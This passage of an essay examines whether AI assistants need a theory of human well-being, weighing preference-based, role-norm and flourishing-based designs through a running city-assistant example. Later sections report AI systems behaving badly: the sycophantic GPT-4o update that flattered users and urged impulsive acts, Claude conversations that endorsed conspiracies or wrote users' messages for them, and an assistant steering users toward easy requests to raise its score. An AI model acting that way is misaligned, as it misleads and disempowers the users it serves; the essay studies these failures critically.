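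Whether Scanlon's standard needs a theory of well-being depends on where it gets its authority. He considered two answers. The naturalist answer is that food is urgent because of facts about what is important in human life, and this seems to require at least part of such a theory. The conventionalist answer is that people with different preferences construct a standard for settling claims, which has authority because it is the best one they can all accept. Scanlon found the reasons for using objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. They would be circular if people said both that food is urgent because everyone would agree that it is, and that everyone would agree because food is urgent.

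### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring this tradition to AI. They divide the "preferentist" approach into four theses and object to each.

The first thesis is that people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences, and that a utility function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people make systematic errors and can't always compare their options. Someone choosing between risking poverty in a democracy and living securely in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. Two residents may both prefer the choir to the pool, one for the company and the other because she is afraid of water, so they would react differently if the choir moved online.

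The second thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that developers should design AI systems to do the same. Its defenders argue that others can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the resident can't rank the choir against the pool. She swaps a choir place that includes a free songbook for a pool pass, then swaps the pass for a choir place without the songbook. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up worse off by her own ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself without filling the gap, by refusing any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having.

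On the third thesis, an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. But preferences change, vary with context and depend on other people. A system that adds up its scores across contexts also has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. For example, a city assistant might score 0.9 for answering a question about opening times and 0.5 for helping with a housing appeal. It would score 7 in total for five requests of each kind, but 9 if it could get residents to make all ten requests about opening times.

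The fourth thesis extends the third to groups, so that a system serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. Its supporters appeal to a theorem of Harsanyi's. If each person's preferences and the system's own satisfy the axioms of expected utility, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

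U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and choosing them means comparing one person's gains with another's. The data may also be about the wrong question. If most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, that is evidence of what they enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether copyright holders should have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that maximising everyone's preferences is computationally intractable and that no developer has the incentives to do it impartially.

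A preference-satisfaction theorist could accept much of this and keep her theory of well-being. She can admit that people's preferences have gaps and that a rater's answers are poor evidence of what he wants for himself. The objections count more strongly against the idea that a system can decide what to do using a single score learned from choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. They think developers already do something like this, because the raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is truthful or follows instructions, not whether they want it for themselves. On their account, a good general-purpose assistant is uncertain about what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects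 her values, which may take priority over her immediate requests, and refuses to help her harm others.

The people a system affects should negotiate these norms. Where they can't, developers could use norms that those people would hypothetically accept. If people still disagree and the system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and in those cases Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

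Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to justify a system's goals to each person affected, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This test comes from Scanlon's later work. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) is still drawn to the idea that morality is about justifying our actions to others, but says that developing a specific moral theory from it may well have been a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can keep the idea without his theory, but they would then have less to say about which objections are reasonable.

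### A public assistant that never ranks by benefit

Suppose the city redesigns its assistant along these lines. If the resident asks for choirs that meet on Thursdays within two kilometres, it lists every one, nearest first. It mentions that enrolment closes on Friday and offers to book a place. Her four comedy bookings don't remove anything from the list, and she can turn off the weekly message or take her records elsewhere. If she cancels the choir on Tuesday and wants her place back on Wednesday, the assistant rebooks it and charges the usual fee, without asking which decision reflected her real preference.

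The assistant deals with urgent requests first. If one resident needs help with an eviction notice and another wants the last comedy ticket, the first resident gets the next available adviser, however badly the second wants the ticket. The city reports to the council how many requests the assistant completed and how accurate its information was, but doesn't report a gain in well-being.

The theories behind this design sometimes disagree. In November the resident might ask the assistant to hide comedy until March, then ask for it back in January. By Sugden's rule, the assistant should restore it at once. Under a role norm, what the assistant should do depends on what residents would agree to, and they might agree to a day's delay.

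Sugden also addresses people as consumers, while a city answers to voters. He accepts that people in a small town might vote to preserve its traditional shops but prefer to shop at the new hypermarket, and he treats neither preference as more authoritative. If residents vote for the calendar to list local groups first, the city can't decide from his opportunity criterion alone whether to follow the vote or their clicks.

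### Ranking when attention is limited

The weekly message can still put only one recommendation at the top, and nobody's request settles which one. Sugden's own example of a drinks cabinet shows that placement can change what people choose. A resident may be free to attend any of 1,000 events, but if she reads only ten listings, she has little practical opportunity to attend the rest.

Sugden doubts that having many options harms people. He points out that later research failed to replicate a well-known experiment in which shoppers bought less jam when they could sample 24 kinds instead of six. He also notes that Amazon and Wal-Mart succeed by offering enormous ranges. But Amazon's customers find things through its search rankings, so its success doesn't show that a large range is useful without such rankings.

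The city could choose listings at random. But if the resident would seriously consider 20 of the 1,000 events and each weekly message lists ten, about four messages in five would include none of the 20. To do better, the assistant has to predict what she might choose, as a click-based recommender does. The city can describe the prediction as a way to save her time, but it has to decide whether to base it on her bookings, her survey answers or what she concluded that Sunday. It could let her choose, but many people never change a default setting.

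Sugden's discussion of insurance suggests another solution. Most people will admit that they don't read all the small print, so they can reasonably approve of a regulator who decides which clauses matter most and makes companies display them prominently. The regulator can judge importance largely by how much money a clause might cost customers, and money is useful to them whatever they want from life. The same reasoning would justify putting a deadline for claiming benefits above a comedy night, but it doesn't help to rank comedy, choir and swimming.

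Because attention is limited, the city therefore has to rank the options somehow, but it doesn't have to rank them by benefit. It can rank by distance, deadline or predicted choice without claiming that the result tracks anyone's well-being. However, it can then no longer defend the ranking as good for residents. If predicted choices keep comedy at the top all winter, the city can only reply that residents accepted the procedure.

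### Whether a view of the good comes back in

Deciding which opportunities matter is harder to do neutrally. If the city closes its only pool and adds 50 comedy nights, residents have 49 more options, but few people would say that they have more opportunity. Sugden's rule doesn't rank the two situations, because some residents would prefer the pool and others one of the new comedy nights. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden suggests measuring how well people's options would satisfy the range of preferences they might have, whatever they actually prefer. That explains why the pool counts for more than a 51st comedy night. But somebody has to decide which possible preferences to include, and how many people must be likely to have one before the city pays to satisfy it.

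Harms raise a similar difficulty. A rule might have the assistant warn someone who is about to spend his rent money on a casino trip, but not someone who is about to spend an evening on bad television. The engineer who writes that rule has decided that losing one's home is serious and wasting an evening isn't. Thomas Nagel made a related objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods, such as income and freedom of movement, are more useful for some ways of life than for others. They do more for a person who wants a career than for one who wants to live in a close religious community, which depends on its other members staying.

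Defenders can admit that a list of basic goods isn't neutral but reply that accepting it commits people to much less than accepting a theory of well-being. The man with the monument can agree that his neighbours should help the hungry before builders, and still believe that the monument matters more to his own life than food. A hedonist and an Aristotelian can support the same rule about evictions because each expects to need its protection one day. Their agreement covers what people may claim from one another and leaves open what is good for them in itself. A city that follows the list relies on a political judgment, which residents can change by voting.

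This reply succeeds for housing, food, safety and basic liberties, because people with very different ideas of the good life can accept a rough order of importance among them. It would fail if the list grew to cover most of what people do in their free time. It also fails if the only reason for the list is that these goods make people's lives go best, since the city would then be relying on a theory of well-being. Appealing to what residents would hypothetically agree to carries the same risk, because engineers who guess what residents would accept may fill the gaps with their own idea of a good life.

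Appealing to the norms of a role doesn't guarantee that designers can avoid considering well-being either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how to balance users' short-term wishes against their long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants. A city can set that question aside only if looking after residents' long-term well-being isn't part of its assistant's role, and residents might decide that it should be. Suppose a widower has stopped going out since his wife died and asks the assistant only when the bins will be collected. An assistant that only carries out requests will tell him the right day. If his neighbours want it to mention the lunch club too, they have to decide whether loneliness is an urgent need, like hunger, or whether they just think his life would go better with company.

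## The case for building in an account of human flourishing

Suppose the widower's neighbours decide that his life would go better with company, and want the assistant to mention the lunch club for that reason. The city could do this openly by giving the assistant an account of human flourishing (what living well as a whole involves) that includes friendship. The city would then be relying on at least part of a substantive theory of well-being. Supporters of this approach think a city that ranks evenings by clicks already relies on such a theory and should admit it.

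### What preferences leave out

A preference ranking leaves out people's reasons, so it can't separate what they value from what merely influences them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. The data look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Excluding the choices people make while addicted or badly informed doesn't avoid the problem, because such corrections depend on evaluative assumptions, as Fumagalli concedes.

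Edelman and colleagues also argue that nobody can find out people's preferences without a theory of value. A calendar of 1,000 events contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a survey might ask about ten of them. To learn whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when it would be unkind, and she will think of those questions only if she already has some idea of what integrity is. This shows that designers need ideas about what people care about. But an anthropologist can ask good questions about witchcraft without believing in it, and designers may likewise be able to ask about people's values without having their own view of what is good for people.

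Another argument is that residents can debate an explicit account. If the city publishes a list with friendship, health and learning on it, the devout neighbour can complain at a council meeting that worship is missing. He would find it much harder to object to a weight of 0.3 on clicks, even if he knew about it. Disclosure alone doesn't favour the list, since a city could also publish its click weights. The list has an advantage only because people can give reasons for and against the things on it.

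Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to treating preferences as the final measure of value. He mainly criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he reads as holding that the right action is whichever one best fulfils human preferences overall. On that view, feeding a few Christians to the lions seems right if enough bloodthirsty Romans want to watch. Preferences may also rest on prejudice. Tasioulas concludes that ethics has to include reflection on what our preferences should be.

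The lions example is mainly an objection to adding up everyone's preferences. A preference-satisfaction theorist could reply that the spectators do benefit, but that the Christians' rights forbid the spectacle anyway. Tasioulas's point about reflection is a bigger problem for a city assistant, because the resident who thought back to last winter and settled on the choir was asking what to want, and a list of her earlier wants could not have answered that question.

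### What the system would represent

Tasioulas gives achievement, understanding, friendship and play as examples of the elements of well-being. He adds that such goods are often incommensurable, so there may be no single best option, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of democracy and security. If he is right, no function could score every evening and identify the best one, and an assistant should rule out the poor options and let the resident choose among the rest. Tasioulas thinks people express and develop their characters by making such choices. He also rejects theories that define well-being as an end state, such as pleasure or a satisfied preference, because a government could bring that state about by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks the core of well-being is engaging successfully in valuable pursuits.

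Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values anyone should hold. One restriction is that a person must care about a value for more than what it leads to, so acquiring wealth would not normally qualify. Others are that a value should have some connection with people's actual practices, or that people can explain why it improves on the value it replaces. An AI system would store people's values in this form, along with the reasons behind them, and use them to decide what to do in new situations.

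The paper's main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, developed with others. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to hard requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the model asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they came to mention chances for her to consult trusted mentors and ways to connect the choice with her faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser in that situation. Software combined these judgments into a "moral graph" and identified the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not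 win.

This is good evidence that people will accept such a procedure, but it is less clear whether the procedure is neutral about the good. A participant may believe that scripture settles the matter, and the interview turns the scriptural command he follows into advice about mentors. He might say that this clarified his view, or that it replaced it. A consistent hedonist values friendship only for the pleasure it brings, so a filter that removes whatever is merely a means would remove friendship from her values and leave only pleasure. Although the grammar doesn't specify which things are good, it fits some people's ideas of the good better than other people's.

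The capability approach, which grew out of Sen's objection to Rawls, assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. Two residents may hold the same pool pass, but if one uses a wheelchair and the pool has no hoist, only the other can swim. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* defines a system's value as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it, taking into account who gains and who loses. It names physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and leaves the list open.

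A system designed this way would keep a separate score for each heading. Officials could combine the scores only by using weights they had disclosed, and no gain could make up for pushing people below a basic minimum. For example, suppose the minimum for health is 4 out of 10, and a programme would raise a neighbourhood's enjoyment from 5 to 9 while lowering its health from 5 to 3. The total would rise by 2, but the city would have to reject the programme. The people affected would help set the headings, weights and minimums.

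Capabilities, like Sugden's proposed measure of opportunity, explain why the city's only pool matters more than a 51st comedy night. But someone still has to decide which abilities are important, since residents also have trivial ones, such as being able to count blades of grass. A city that enables residents to swim also leaves them free not to. The approach helps less with choosing what to put at the top of the weekly message, because the resident can already go to the pool, the choir and the comedy night.

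In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that developers should make flourishing a technical target alongside safety. They compare current alignment research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. They discuss hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, as well as perfectionism, the view that people live well by developing human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom, but decline to choose between them. Under their proposal, a system would represent many human goods and the trade-offs between them, and users and communities would decide which goals it pursued.

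They don't choose because, they argue, the elements support one another. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. That describes lives in which everything goes well together, but it doesn't help with Plant's struggling painter, who should become an accountant according to hedonism but may do better to keep painting according to a theory based on achievement. A system that ranks neither theory above the other has to defer to her own decision, so in hard cases the proposal comes close to pragmatic subjectivism. Laukkonen and colleagues do suggest that organisations could base their systems on values that recur across cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life, though they concede that even these are not universal.

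The most specific training target comes from *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that every provider of language models should offer at least one widely available mode that optimises for users' long-term well-being. In the paper's example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each answer separately would not penalise this pattern.

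Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost. Developers could score each answer for features that psychologists link with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. Or they could follow up with users and favour whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the second method can help train individual answers towards a long-term goal, but doesn't determine what that goal should be.

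Some proponents of building in an account of flourishing say they are not committed to any single philosophical doctrine, and propose measures such as regret, progress towards goals and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These measures can conflict. Honest advice that ends a relationship might lower someone's satisfaction for a year but spare them ten years of regret. A developer who trains on satisfaction after one year will get a more soothing assistant than one who trains on regret, so the developer's choice of what to measure, and when, largely settles what the assistant treats as good for the user, as a theory of well-being would.

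### Scoring models on flourishing

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tried to measure how well language models support a good life. Gloo, a technology company, directed the research. Their benchmark has 1,229 questions under seven headings: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters are questions with a correct answer, such as which prayer is most important in Judaism. The rest are open, such as "Is it better to pay off debt or save money?"

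Other language models act as expert judges and score the open-ended answers using 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. An answer gains one point if it deepens the user's sense of purpose and loses 100 points if it promotes harmful behaviour. Judges for other headings also score an answer if they consider it relevant. For example, the relationships judge also scores advice on retirement savings if it mentions talking to one's family.

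The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores under the seven headings (the seventh root of their product), so a low score under one heading lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 came first of 28 models with 72 out of 100. It scored between 66 and 88 on six headings but only 43 on faith. Without faith, its overall score would have been 78. The lowest model scored 44, and none reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

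The benchmark assumes an objective list. Its core comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships because nearly everyone wants them, and for their own sake. The list therefore rests partly on preferences, but on those almost everyone has about life rather than on one person's clicks. VanderWeele treated financial stability as a means of sustaining the other goods, and membership of a religious community as a pathway to them. Hilliard and colleagues gave faith its own heading, citing research that active churchgoers tend to flourish more in other areas of life. That research suggests that faith may promote well-being, but it doesn't show that faith is part of well-being or should count for as much as health.

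Many individual items assume more than the headings do. More than a fifth of all the questions ask which of two actions is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". For open answers, about 12 of the roughly 30 points depend on whether an answer fits the "principles" of a heading, which the judge model has to work out for itself. Much of the theory is therefore in the judge model, where no resident could inspect it. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mainly on English text may favour Western ideas of well-being. They also say that only a study over time could show whether a model's advice helps people flourish.

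Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives scores for 36 newer models on two versions of the benchmark, one general and one that applies a Christian worldview to the same headings.

| Heading | General average | Christian average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | 9 |
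| Character | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Health | 81 | 75 | 6 |

The best general scores were 83 to 84, but the rise from 72 is poor evidence of progress. The average for faith went from 35 in the original study to 79 five months later, which is probably too large a jump for better models alone to explain. A single model's scores can also be unstable. GPT-5.1 got 83% of the factual character questions right in December 2025 and 37% in June 2026.

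Gloo concludes that leading models are not neutral about values and lean towards secular defaults. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it makes guardrails for models, and the only model that did better on the Christian version in December used Gloo's guardrails. The differences between the headings are still informative. Changing the account of flourishing matters little for health but a lot for faith, happiness and meaning, so a city could probably adopt any mainstream account for its clinics but not for its evening calendar.

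### How much theory developers' guidance contains

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. Laukkonen and colleagues think both already contain a lot of positive alignment. They quote the directives "love humanity, be curious, be warm", which OpenAI added in December 2025. Anthropic's constitution, a document of about 80 pages from January 2026, relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and describes an honest, caring and open-minded character.

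These passages describe what the model should be like and contain very little theory of well-being. A warm and honest adviser could be a hedonist or an Aristotelian, and would give the struggling painter different advice in each case. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves list as open questions which dimensions of well-being the documents should support and how to balance conflicting ideas of a good life.

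OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value, and their requests are normally its best guide to that. Like Hausman, the Spec treats an instruction as evidence, but of what a person values rather than of what is good for her. This is close to deferring to people's own views of what is good for them.

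Care and harm minimisation require more, since a model can't care for someone without some idea of what would be good or bad for her. Platitudes are enough when the danger is injury or fraud. They help less when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a case Edelman and colleagues describe. A model told to be helpful could give him the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas and let him write the answers. Edelman and colleagues object that guidance in ordinary language doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or autonomy, so the model has to interpret it afresh each time. An account of flourishing that includes understanding as part of a good life could fill that gap, though the student might reply that he wants only the qualification.

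### Paternalism and the power to define a good life

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good against their wishes, and a system that aims at flourishing has a standing reason to do it. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to hold her to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Anderson and colleagues suggest how consent might work in practice. The user chooses whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagrees, it gives a short reason based on her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it.

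These safeguards answer most of the objection, but they also reduce the need for an account of flourishing. An assistant that appeals only to the resident's own goals is deferring to her and needs no list of goods. If it appeals to a good she has considered and rejected, her consent to being coached hardly covers that. The account is most useful for people who have no stated goal on the matter, such as the widower, who has never said whether he wants company. Believing that friendship is good for most people gives someone a reason to mention the lunch club to him that they would lack if they only carried out requests.

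Critics also ask whose account the system would use. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Confucian traditions emphasise harmony and duties within relationships, while Buddhist traditions understand flourishing as liberation from craving. Making the list longer doesn't resolve such differences, because achievement and freedom from craving may require opposite advice for someone considering a promotion. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that no list comes from a "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any particular list inadequate or even harmful.

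Rawls held that reasonable people disagree too deeply about ethical truth for a state to base its decisions on it. Tasioulas replies that the respect owed to people who disagree is itself an ethical matter, so the state takes an ethical stand either way. That is correct, but the stand need not be about well-being, because a city government can accept that it owes its residents respect without holding any view about what makes their lives go well.

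Scale makes mistakes in the list more serious. A librarian with odd ideas about the good life affects only the people she talks to, and her colleagues have different ideas. An assistant that undervalues music steers every resident away from it every week, and choirs across the city lose members. Whoever controls the list can also influence how people live. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast their proposal with Chinese law, which requires generative AI to align with the Communist Party's core socialist values. They want many institutions to oversee and adapt models, so that no single one sets the values for everybody. A city could let a parish, a trade union or a sports club publish its own version of the assistant, but the city would still have to decide what to send residents who never picked one.

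Defenders can reply that offering an account is different from imposing it. Health services publish dietary advice without forbidding unhealthy food. The city could likewise publish a list that includes friendship, health, learning, play and worship, and let each resident add, delete or reorder items without giving a reason. A resident who thinks play is a waste of time could delete it. The assistant could name the item behind each suggestion, and the council could revise the list every year after a public consultation.

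This reply answers the charge of imposition only for residents who edit the list, and many won't. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and screen design can steer people even when they are free to choose. If nine residents in ten leave the list as it is, the city's account determines what most of them see. Starting with a thinner account, such as Hersch's compromise, which counts any real experience that a person endorses, would give the city no reason to mention the lunch club to a man who hasn't been there.

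How much the city has to defend depends on how it uses the list. If it mentions the lunch club once, with a reason and an easy way to say no, it needs to defend only the claim that company is usually good for people, which few residents would dispute. Ranking everyone's evenings by a flourishing score would require it to say how much friendship is worth compared with worship. The devout neighbour could reasonably reject any figure the city chose, and if Tasioulas is right about incommensurable goods, there may be no correct figure.

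## When clicks, ratings and considered judgments disagree

A city that doesn't want to defend a list of goods could go back to the signals residents give about themselves. But one resident favours comedy in her bookings, the pool in her survey answers and the choir in her Sunday judgment. The engineers need a way to choose between these conflicting signals without relying on a view of what is good for her.

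### One resident, three rankings

Suppose the engineers turn each signal into a score from 0 to 10. They calculate the click scores from her clicks and bookings and take the ratings from her survey answers. For her considered judgment, they ask her to score the activities after she has looked through the month's calendar and thought about last winter.

| Activity | Clicks | Ratings | Considered judgment |
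|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pool | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Choir | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The assistant then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, as most recommenders do.

| Weights on clicks, ratings and judgment | Comedy | Pool | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Equal | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 |

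Each activity comes first under some set of weights, and the engineers cannot determine from her record which set to use. Even equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on the scales. If the engineers had scored clicks from 0 to 20 and left the other scales alone, comedy would have come first with 26, ahead of the pool with 22 and the choir with 15.

The engineers could avoid scales by counting each signal as one vote. The pool beats comedy on ratings and judgment, and beats the choir on clicks and ratings, so it wins. But the result depends on how many signals they count. If they count clicks, bookings and viewing time separately, comedy beats the pool by three votes to two.

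The assistant can rule out many events without deciding which signal matters most. If a quiz night scores 3, 4 and 4, the pool scores higher on every signal, so no positive weights could put the quiz first. Comedy, the pool and the choir each lead on one signal, so the assistant can't choose between them this way. The engineers could look for the weights that best predict how much residents benefit, but, as with noisy scores, they would need an independent measure of benefit.

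### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how far clicks and ratings diverge on Twitter (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

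Overall, users rated the tweets that the ranking selected slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the ranking's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

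These modest differences suggest that a platform trying to follow stated preferences could rely on engagement for much of its content but would need a correction for political content. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study compared the two feeds at only one point in time.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and its tweets left users happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the engagement-based feed did,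 but about as much towards the other side.

This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found no such narrowing among young adults who curated their own news feeds. They favoured high-quality sources when curating, though not in what they engaged with, and their feeds included about as much content from across political lines as an engagement-maximising feed did.

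In a further test, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the other side. The resulting feed was much less hostile, and it didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. But nothing the user clicked or said determined this tie-break, so someone had to decide that hostility was bad. They could defend that decision by its effects on public debate, without claiming anything about the reader's well-being, but a city that recommends evening classes rarely has such a reason.

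### When ratings reward agreement

Ratings can mislead too when a developer trains a system to increase them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

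OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weights on these signals shape how a model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 6 and a flattering one 4, while the thumbs data scores them 6 and 9. If the thumbs data has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 6 to 5. If it has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6, even though no user has changed their mind about either answer.

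Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this a mistake, adding that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

To interpret feedback in this way, a company needs some standard other than the feedback, but it needn't be a theory of well-being. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and a company can object to flattery simply because it is dishonest, much as the norms of an adviser's role forbid it. But dishonesty doesn't explain everything that was wrong with the update. A true statement can fuel someone's anger, and an assistant can sincerely encourage a user to resign on impulse. To object to those answers, OpenAI needed some idea, perhaps only a platitude, of what is bad for users.

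In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings are often better informed, because users know by then how the advice turned out. But a user who still believes the model's flattery may remain satisfied for years.

### Approval of disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this problem in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mainly looked for conversations that could disempower the user. In some of these, Claude agreed with a user that he was the target of a conspiracy.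 In others, it declared a user's partner abusive or wrote every message a user sent to someone he was dating.

The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

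Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Ratings varied more where the transcript contained signs that the user had actually been disempowered. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most didn't seem to realise that anything was wrong. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then protesting that "it wasn't me". The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers identified users who had acted against their values by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend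 to rate it poorly. Even so, the contrast suggests that a rating depends a lot on whether the user has noticed the harm.

The higher ratings don't prove that users like being disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. A user may have liked a reply because it was warm and detailed, despite the feature that led the researchers to flag it. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

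Sharma and colleagues mention another possibility, that people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who is tired of deciding may really want Claude to tell her whether to leave her job. On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, she benefits when it does. Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the decision fits her deeper values, which they think each person must discover for herself. They therefore give her lasting principles authority over her approval at the time, without judging her by a list of goods. An engineer who gives the resident's Sunday judgment more weight than her clicks makes a similar choice.

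They also tested whether a preference model, also called a reward model, would steer an assistant towards disempowering answers. They created 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the answer with the highest preference-model score is selected from N answers. A larger N optimises more strongly for that score.

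Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering. If a preference model always scores these below the rest, the highest-scoring of four sampled answers will be disempowering only when all four are, which happens about 6% of the time. If the model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the share stays at 50% however many answers are sampled. The standard preference model was closer to the second case, since the share of disempowering answers did not change much under stronger optimisation.

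This is more encouraging than the user ratings were, but it doesn't show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is safe. Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test one trained only on thumbs data. Their grader was also noisy, sometimes classifying identical advice differently because one version ended with a phrase like "but you know best". The result does suggest that ordinary preference training may not be enough to reduce disempowerment, and that developers who want to reduce it will have to explicitly reward responses that avoid it.

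### A model of inconsistent preferences

Such conflicts need not come from commercial motives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can fail its users even if it cares only about their welfare. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest wishes the host would take the bowl away.

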